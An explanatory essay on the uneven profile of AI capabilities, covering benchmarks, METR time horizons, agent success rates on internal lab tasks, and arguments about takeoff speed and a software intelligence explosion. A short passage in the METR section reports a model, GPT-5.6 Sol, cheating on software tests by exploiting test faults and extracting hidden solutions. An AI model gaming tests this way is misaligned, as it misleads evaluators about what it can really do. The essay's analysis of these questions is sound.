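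Spatial reasoning has improved from a low base. Marcus complained in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025) that the new Grok 3 could not correctly label the basic parts of a bicycle. On Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent, about twice the previous record of 20 per cent. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that Sutton's "bitter lesson" is starting to hold in robotics. The score alone can't show that, because it doesn't separate the effect of computing power from that of better training data, and more than half the benchmark remains unsolved.

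Results from the strongest models on paid work are patchy. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on assignments from real occupations, such as writing a legal brief. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, although the company defines AGI partly by economically valuable work. The missing score leaves open how well Astra does such work. On GDPx, a rival benchmark from SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall. It scored 37.6 per cent on the part that measures alignment, four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. More targeted training could explain that gain just as well as a larger model could.

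### Similar profiles at different levels

Separate tests can't show whether a system's abilities are evening out overall. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* comes closer by comparing six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question demanded of various abilities, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand that system could handle in each of eight groups of abilities.

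The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average level of 3.7, while the four weakest averaged between about 2.6 and 2.9. All six profiles had broadly the same shape, but the better systems' lead varied by ability. The systems differed little in knowledge and language. Planning actions was a weak spot for the other five systems, the best of which reached only 2.37, but Gemini reached 4.25. Keeping track of unseen objects and reasoning about what actions will do remained among Gemini's weakest abilities.

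The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The systems correctly answered 46 per cent of the questions that involved unseen objects and 59 per cent of those that involved factual knowledge, a much smaller difference than the one between the estimated levels, 0.29 and 5.59. The three weakest abilities were also the ones that the statistical model separated least well from the others. A level of 3 in planning is not equivalent to a level of 3 in language, and because no people took the test, it cannot show which abilities are below human level. Nearly all the questions were text, and the systems tested did not include the flagship models of late 2026. The systems also had no tools. A program that keeps a list of objects, for example, might largely remove the weakness in tracking them without any change to the model.

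### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in programming and related fields, and has each model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

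ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β ln(*h* / *t*)

Here *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off with length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures give a β of about 0.58, and the same curve would put its 95 per cent horizon at roughly two minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring very high reliability accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects horizons at very high reliability to be growing at a similar rate.

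*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

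More compute for reinforcement learning could explain much of this growth, but so could training on tasks that happen to resemble METR's. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the tasks in one important range were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and that OpenAI has said it trains its Codex models for these skills. The range then contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon.

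The longest horizon estimates are the least certain. The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its collection had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Its estimated horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts, and METR considered neither figure reliable.

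Even an exact horizon would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of how these tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few carry a heavy penalty for a mistake. METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

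METR therefore revised its tests in November and added tasks that need more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) sets out METR's current position that the abilities useful for AI research are rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Models did poorly on judgement. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The result for test design would mean more with a comparison to tests designed by people, since METR's staff might also reject many of those.

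METR has also tried to measure open-ended research in money. Since May 2024, volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Above a budget of about $3,300, even the best model was worse value than a person. The weakness had begun to shrink, but the test did not include the newest models.

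### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct check on these horizons is how agents perform in ordinary work. OpenAI and Google have both published agents' success rates on real tasks inside their own companies. From these figures, Naam estimated in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools.

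To compare these with METR's tests, he used a rule of thumb that every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double a model's 80 per cent horizon. The resulting predictions were about nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long, and about six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled programmers, while someone who knows the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the predictions would still be three or four times too long.

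Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Results for longer tasks fit this argument less well. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. October's agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than March's agents had on tasks half as long. A rough calculation with METR's curve suggests that the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate doubled every three to five months, much as in METR's own tests. Naam could still be right about the 80 per cent horizon if agents improved greatly at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones.

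OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success rates also vary greatly between kinds of work, as shown by these figures from OpenAI and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
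| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The lowest rate is for a kind of programming, although programming is among the easiest skills to train with automatic checks. So systems can be weak at some tasks within a field where they are generally strong. Task length may partly explain this, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing the software that serves a model to millions of people. In OpenAI's broader categories, the rates were 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

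METR and Naam agree that tidy tests exaggerate what models can do at work, but they differ more over what to expect next. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and credited most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. That finding covers only the acceleration, so growing compute may still have driven much of the earlier, steadier progress.

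### What users notice

Users of the newest models also complain about different things. In 2025, Mollick suggested that o3 might count as "Jagged AGI". In November 2026, he called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. By AGI he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work that can be done on a computer. He no longer thinks the unevenness in the model's abilities consists of simple errors, which makes it harder to describe.

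He asked the model to rebuild a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. He also asked for an original research paper. The model found a good question about company registration fees, gathered the data and analyzed it, and he thought this work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. It had also failed to register its methods in advance, although he had asked it to.

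Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Several users he quotes praise its mathematics. At Every, a company whose staff of 30 tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried Astra switched back to it. Staff found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too soon when building software. A newer model can therefore be worse than an older one in some respects.

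These are impressions, because Mollick chose tasks that interested him, Mowshowitz collected reactions from people who had chosen to post them, and neither scored the models against people under the same conditions. But the complaints resemble METR's findings about judgement, and they suggest that part of the weakness has moved from doing the work to judging whether it is good. Training models on scores assigned by a program could produce this pattern, and so could vague instructions, as Mollick concedes.

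### Forecasts that can now be checked

In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. If that means matching a capable person in every area, he was wrong. Of the models METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5 could handle the longest tasks at a 50 per cent success rate, judged by how long the tasks take people. At an 80 per cent success rate, it could handle only tasks that take people less than half an hour.

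Another optimistic forecast in spring 2025 was that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks longer than an hour. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, thought this absurd. In March 2026, agents completed only 23 per cent of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. That counts against the forecast, though these tasks are longer than an hour and "a reasonable job" is a lower standard than finishing without help.

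Marcus's record is mixed. In February 2025 he accepted that extra reasoning time would help in mathematics and programming, but doubted it would work well in the open-ended real world. METR's results on judgement broadly match what he expected, but Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against him. He also told readers to expect a major correction in the AI business, "possibly soon". He gave no date, but Anthropic has since had a very successful stock market listing.

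*A Bear Case*, a forum post that Thane Ruthenis wrote in early 2025, made more specific predictions:

- **GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4.** GPT-5 turned out clearly better, but it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so this did not test his claim that a hundred times the compute would disappoint.
- **AI would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025.** Here the sceptic was too optimistic about AI, at least for Tier 4, which did not exist when he wrote. It fell in September 2026.
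- **Longer reasoning would probably not "solve" mathematics.** Mathematics is not solved, but proofs of open conjectures go well beyond what he expected. He had warned that success here might invalidate his other predictions.
- **Reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond fields with easy verification.** This has held up better than the others, given METR's results on judgement. Mollick's experience with business plans and literary research suggests that it is too strong.

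Ruthenis also thought that language models could solve only problems whose solutions were in, or very close to, their training data. Astra's Erdős proofs fit that view only if "close" is defined very broadly.

Some forecasts of slower progress have also missed so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the tenfold yearly growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold yearly growth and so shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast has another year to run. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR estimates that the factor at Anthropic is about 2.

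The best-known fast forecast is a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*. According to Naam, it predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, but METR's latest figure is about a week. Mowshowitz points out that METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. If both are right, AI is helping researchers more than the scenario predicted, but the tasks it can complete by itself are much shorter.

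## How a few weak abilities affect the passage past human level

AI systems can speed up a researcher's work a good deal but still can't do much of it alone. People disagree about what this means for "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Some expect the remaining weaknesses to hold back overall progress. Others expect AI to find ways around them, or to be far past human level by the time the last one disappears.

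### The slowest part of the job

The delay argument starts from the fact that large undertakings need many abilities at once.

1. Surpassing people at something like running a hospital or a research programme takes many different abilities.
2. If an AI system lacks one of them, people have to do that part of the work at their usual speed.
3. As the other parts get faster, the part left to people takes up most of the time.

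Therefore a single weak ability can keep the whole close to human speed, however strong the other abilities become.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and its parts have to follow one another. If AI does 90 hours' worth of it 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 hours. The other 10 hours don't change, so the job takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times faster. If AI can do 99 hours' worth, the job takes just under 2 hours and runs about 50 times faster. In general, if AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

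1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

| Share of the work AI can do | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

When AI can do 90 per cent of the work, making it ten times faster hardly helps, so extra run-time compute would be wasted on most of the job. But the bottom rows show that automating the last part of the work can help a lot. If AI is 1,000 times as fast as a person, going from 99 to 100 per cent of the work makes the job 11 times faster. The same arithmetic therefore implies a long delay and then a jump in speed.

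Mollick calls the weak points "bottlenecks" in *The Shape of AI*, a late 2025 essay in One Useful Thing. One of his examples is a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated twelve Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies. It took two days, compared with about 12 years of work by the traditional method, and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email a study's authors for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1 per cent of the errors, but a person still had to take part because of them. If that person's share were 1 per cent of the original 12 years, it would take about six weeks, which would be nearly all of the total time.

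Some of Mollick's bottlenecks have nothing to do with ability. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but researchers still have to recruit patients for clinical trials and wait for the results.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) makes the same argument about the whole economy. He observes that computers can invert matrices, a standard calculation on tables of numbers, very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines can do the vast majority of such "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a preliminary estimate, based on American data, that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. On their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which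 improve faster.

A weak link delays growth only while it stays weak. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes an economic model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough. The last column of the table shows why in a simple case. If the share of the work left to people halved every year, the limit on the speed-up would double every year, even though people would always have some of the work. The delay argument therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

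### Why the effects come in lurches

Companies know where their systems are weak and work hardest on those points. Mollick calls such a weak point a "reverse salient", a term he borrows from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes found that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, and that the whole system could move forward once somebody solved it.

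Mollick gives the example of making slides from a book. Language models could already read a book and pick out its main points, but they had to write computer code to draw each slide, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce a whole slide as a picture with readable text. This made the models' understanding of books much more useful, even though that understanding had not improved.

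How much it helps to improve AI at one step of a job also depends on the steps before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms automate, includes the cost of passing work between people and AI, which makes AI most valuable when it can do several steps in a row.

Suppose a job has five steps, each of which takes a person 20 minutes. AI does a step almost instantly, but whenever it hands work back, a person spends 15 minutes checking it. If AI can do only the first, third and fifth steps, the job takes 85 minutes instead of 100, because the person does two steps and makes three checks. If AI then learns the second step, it can do the first three before handing the work back, and the job takes 50 minutes. Once it learns the fourth, only one check remains, and the job takes 15 minutes. The first three abilities together saved 15 minutes, and the last two saved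 35 minutes each.

The example assumes that one check is enough for a long run of steps, which is true only if the AI is reliable. But it helps explain why years of AI progress might barely show up in the economy and then show up all at once. Small economic effects so far are therefore poor evidence that the remaining abilities are far off.

### Far ahead by the time the last ability arrives

The overshoot argument uses the same uneven profile to reach a more dramatic conclusion.

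1. An AI is fully human-level only when it matches people at every ability.
2. Its abilities reach that level at different times.
3. Those that get there early keep improving.

Therefore an AI that has just become fully human-level will already be far beyond people at most things.

Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, pointed out that any machine with the full set of human skills would be much better than people at arithmetic, so she thought the term "human-level" misleading. On this view, there is no period when AI and people are equal.

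Invented figures show how large the overshoot could be. Let 1 stand for human level, and suppose that an AI's programming is at 1, its planning at 1/16 and its ability to keep track of objects at 1/256. All three double every four months. Keeping track of objects needs eight doublings, so it reaches human level after 32 months, when planning is at 16 and programming at 256. The abilities are exactly as uneven as they were at the start, but all are now at or above human level. Mollick discusses a popular drawing by the writer Tomas Pueyo that makes the same point, that AI may stay relatively bad at some things and still become better at them than any person.

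Some evidence suggests that weak and strong abilities improve at about the same speed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks and from data on Tesla's self-driving software. Models' horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming and reasoning, but were doubling about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is consistent with a fiftyfold gap of between five and six doublings at roughly four months each.

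*Where's my ten minute AGI?* describes a set of computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. People succeeded about 73 per cent of the time, and the best AI systems a little over 40 per cent. Yet AI could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Judging by the Browser Use tests, AI has become much better at using computers since then.

Other abilities have improved more slowly. The self-driving software improved at only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. If the slowest ability in the example improved at that rate, it would take more than 13 years to reach human level. Programming would meanwhile double 40 times and end up about a trillion times above human level. That figure is implausible, since something would surely stop the growth first. Still, as long as the strong abilities keep improving, a slower rate for the slowest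 ability means that it takes longer to reach human level and that the others overshoot that level by more. If companies concentrate on the slowest ability and it speeds up, both the wait and the overshoot shrink.

The argument would fail if even one ability levelled off below human level, because AI would then never match people at everything. Mollick raises this objection to Pueyo. He thinks AI might become extremely capable without ever covering everything people do, and gives models' lack of permanent memory as an example. METR's data can't rule this out. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it studied very few domains with short horizons, and it warned that the date of full automation will probably depend on the last skills to be automated.

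Even a large lead over people may not bring much better results. According to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, chess computers with vast amounts of time to analyse the opening mostly choose moves that people have played for decades. The gap between people and machines is far smaller there than in multiplication. The essay suggests that people may already be close to the useful limit on some complex problems, but leaves the question open.

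### A period of modest superiority

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, which Steve Newman wrote when GPT-4 was among the best models, is about the stage between human-level AI and AI vastly beyond that level. He defines intermediate superintelligence as the point when AI begins to modestly exceed human ability at almost all economically meaningful tasks. He expects this stage to be messy and to last for years, if not decades.

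He relies partly on the delay argument, that AI researchers need expensive hardware for their experiments, so a million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. He also expects AI to master engineering tasks one after another, with the complex and novel ones last. But he thinks AI may master each one quickly, because small differences in skill multiply. A poor planner who uses twice as many steps, and takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long for the project. A modest improvement could therefore take a model from failing at a task to doing it easily.

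If the overshoot argument is right, no system will fit Newman's definition exactly, because a system modestly ahead of people at its weakest abilities would be enormously ahead at its strongest. The period he describes could still occur, with AI doing more and more of the work and people doing the rest.

How long that period seems to last depends on when we count it as starting, so people who agree on every event could still disagree about whether it was slow or sudden. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the level of a median person on *most* cognitive tasks, and they expect the first one to already be superhuman at many. In the example with equal speeds, two of the three abilities have reached human level after 16 months. If takeoff begins when most abilities reach human level, it starts at that point and includes the 16-month wait for the last one. If it begins only when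 every ability does, it starts at 32 months, when programming is already 256 times above human level.

### Doing without the missing ability

Delay and overshoot both assume that the weak ability has to reach human level. The substitution argument denies this.

1. What usually matters is the result, not how the system gets it.
2. People can reach many results in more than one way.
3. A system with an extraordinary strength may have a way that avoids its weakness.

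Therefore AI can surpass people at a task without matching them at every ability they use for it.

Chess is the classic case. A grandmaster considers few moves and judges them very well. Deep Blue's judgement was much cruder, but it examined so many positions that it won anyway.

Newman makes the same point with a story in which the mathematician John von Neumann calculates so fast that he doesn't need an insight. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The easy solution is to notice that they meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. The hard way is to add up the endless series of trips, which are 12 miles, then 2.4, then 0.48 and so on. Von Neumann supposedly gave the answer at once and, when asked whether he knew the trick, said he had summed the series.

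A strong ability can't substitute for a weak one when there are too many possibilities for it to cover. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly 4 billion in Go. Search alone did not beat the best Go players, and the programs that did had also learned to judge positions. Substitution also fails when there is no test for picking the right answer out of a huge number of candidates, as in writing a novel.

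A weakness is hardest to avoid when it affects the ability that directs the others. If a system can't tell which questions are worth asking, greater speed will mostly produce more answers to poor questions. The overlong research paper that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Mollick is a mild example of this problem.

Even a clumsy substitute for a missing ability can matter a great deal. Suppose AI does nine tenths of a job 100 times faster than a person and finds a roundabout way to do the last tenth at half a person's speed. The whole job then runs about 5 times faster than a person could do it, compared with about 9 times faster if a person did the last tenth. But the job no longer has to wait for a person, so a company with enough hardware can run a thousand such jobs at once, and the limit becomes the supply of computing power rather than the supply of people.

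Where there is no substitute, people can often do the missing part themselves, as they did with the Cochrane reviews. This works best when that part can be separated from the rest. Someone also has to notice that it is missing, and the consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong conclusion did not. On an urgent project, extra staff can reduce the delay. If ten people could share the last tenth of the job equally, the whole job would go about 53 times faster instead of 9. But adding people doesn't raise the limit on what each person can produce, so it can't speed up the whole economy in the same way.

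Genewein and colleagues consider defining a superintelligence as a system that does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. They decide against this definition, partly because the bar could be very high if people keep finding ways to contribute. But it would be a good test of whether any weakness still matters, because a weakness that people can't usefully make up for no longer holds the system back.

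### Large effects without general ability

AI could also change the world a great deal while remaining poor at many things. AI Impacts (2014), a forecasting project, warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine strictly qualifies as human-level. But a machine can be valuable without being general. AI Impacts points out that companies already pay more for some machines, such as microscopes, than for a worker, yet nobody expects those machines to take over the economy. How much an AI system changes the world depends on which abilities it has.

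Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner. A supply chain with ten links works only if all ten hold, so breaking one is enough to stop it. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could not run a bank or a laboratory, but a criminal could use it to hack into the financial system or a virology lab.

That asymmetry has limits, because an attack also takes a chain of steps and can fail at any of them. Defenders can also use the same software skills to find and repair faults first. But Jones's main point stands, because an attacker can choose a target that suits the AI's strengths, while someone running a hospital has to deal with whatever problems arise.

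### Slightly worse systems first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known argument that the change will be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would also transform the world, with almost as much effect on growth and military power. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed.

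Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that grows 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. His "slow" takeoff is therefore very fast by ordinary standards, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls it much faster than any mainstream view. He gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

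Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answered the essay passage by passage in an exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepts that slightly worse systems come first but denies that they must have slightly smaller effects. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies away and the reactor does nothing useful. After 10,000 generations, about one neutron in 22,000 is left. In an almost identical reactor where the average is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same period.

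Yudkowsky's main example from nature is the chimpanzee, which has most of the brain machinery that humans have but has made no progress toward space travel. He infers that some fairly small change let brains shaped by making hand axes and outwitting rivals build spaceships. If AI developers come across a similar change, AI could gain general ability quite suddenly.

Christiano had already replied to this argument in 2018. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so there was no pressure for a weak form of general intelligence to appear early. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so if generality is useful, they will accept other drawbacks to get it as soon as they can, and it will first appear in systems weaker than people. Yudkowsky found it very plausible that generality would first appear in such systems, but he saw no reason why one should need years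 to become dangerous once its owner gave it 100 times the computing power.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI can be useful when it is only partly general. The record since 2021 favours Christiano on this. Yudkowsky asked what kind of AI would generalise widely enough to have a big economic impact without being able to improve itself or master everything. Today's language models fit that description fairly well. They do useful work in many fields, and companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips for AI, yet the models' judgement is still poor and people still have to supply much of the direction. Progress has mostly been steady too. In a 2026 Sana Labs talk, Ethan Mollick said that the frontier of AI abilities usually just expands outwards. He named one sudden change in its shape, when the first reasoning models turned out to be very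 good at tasks that earlier models did badly.

But world output has not come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's own test is still undecided. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth to continue up to the end, partly because regulation and slow adoption would stop weaker systems from having much effect. Both men would predict ordinary growth for a period before takeoff, so we can't use it to judge which of them is right about the takeoff itself.

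Steady progress below a threshold also does not prove that no threshold exists. In a reactor, each neutron added from outside leads to 10 in total when the multiplication figure is 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, so anyone who measures this total can see the critical point coming. It is less clear what to measure in AI. If the last missing ability is one that lets all the others work without people, an average score across dozens of benchmarks might hardly change when AI gains it.

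## Whether the passage could be sudden

AI research is an obvious candidate for such a threshold. An AI that could do this research without people could help develop whatever abilities it still lacked, and its successors could do it better. Good described this loop in 1965. How sudden the result would be depends partly on whether the improvements come from more computing power or from better algorithms, since a company can change its software much faster than it can build a data centre.

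### Chips take years, software takes weeks

A takeoff driven by computing power has a financial feedback loop, in which companies earn more from better models and spend the earnings on chips to train still better ones. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026), the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was on course to grow eightfold in 2026. But turning the money into chips and data centres takes years. An AI that designed a much better chip would still have to wait for a factory to make it.

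A better algorithm can run on chips that a company already owns. Using it may require a new training run, which takes weeks or months, but no construction. If AI improved its own algorithms faster and faster while the hardware stayed the same, that would be a software-only intelligence explosion, the most sudden kind of takeoff that people seriously discuss. It would only partly support the claim that computing power is enough, because the existing hardware would have sufficed only after people or AI had found much better ways to use it.

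### From a compute-centred model to a software one

Forecasters used to treat computing power as the main driver. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a model of how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of the mental work in the economy to being able to do all of it. He guessed that training an AI that could do all of it would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020, and that training one that could do 20 per cent would take about ten thousand times less. The model then simulated growth in spending, chips and algorithms, all of which sped up as AI took over more of the research behind them. His central estimate for the passage was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one.

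The ten-thousandfold gap measures how unevenly AI's abilities arrive. If every ability arrived at the same level of effective compute, there would be no gap and the passage would be instantaneous. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein's team estimated, crossing the gap would take four years without help from AI, so the extra spending and AI's own contribution shortened the passage only modestly in Davidson's model.

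Davidson's later models start at the point where AI has already automated software research, and hold the hardware fixed. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Those odds reflect their judgement about several inputs that nobody has measured well, the most important being how quickly research gets harder.

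### When progress feeds on itself

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Davidson explains that many models of the software explosion describe these diminishing returns with a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is more than 1, but slows down if it is less than 1, even with AI doing all the research.

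The reason for the threshold is that, on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. To double efficiency again, they have to multiply the total amount of research by 2^(1/*r*), but there are now twice as many of them. So each doubling takes longer or shorter than the one before by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

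| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 23 days | 26 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7 years | 27 years |

The table keeps *r* constant, but *r* would have to fall as software approached its maximum possible efficiency, and any explosion would end there. The table also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research done, though adding parallel agents usually increases output by less than that.

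A common way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose those inputs, researchers and the computers they use for experiments, grow fourfold a year. Genewein's threefold growth in efficiency then gives an *r* of log 3 / log 4, or 0.79, which is too low for an explosion. Ho's best guess of tenfold growth gives 1.66, which is high enough, but Ho's full range, from 2-fold to 50-fold, gives anything from 0.5 to 2.8. Public estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to show which side of the threshold we are on.

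Some algorithms help more in larger training runs. Correcting for this would lower *r*, because a company's training runs would not grow much during a software explosion. In Davidson's invented example, the correction lowers *r* by about a quarter. That would hardly matter if *r* were 2, but an *r* of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9.

### Waiting for experiments

AI research also needs computers on which to test ideas. If hardware is fixed, a million new AI researchers may mostly stand in a queue for it. Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") is a standard one. With equal weights, it is

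*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *Y* is the output of research, *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power for experiments, all measured so that today's level is 1. The elasticity σ describes how easily labour can replace computing power. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

*Y* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

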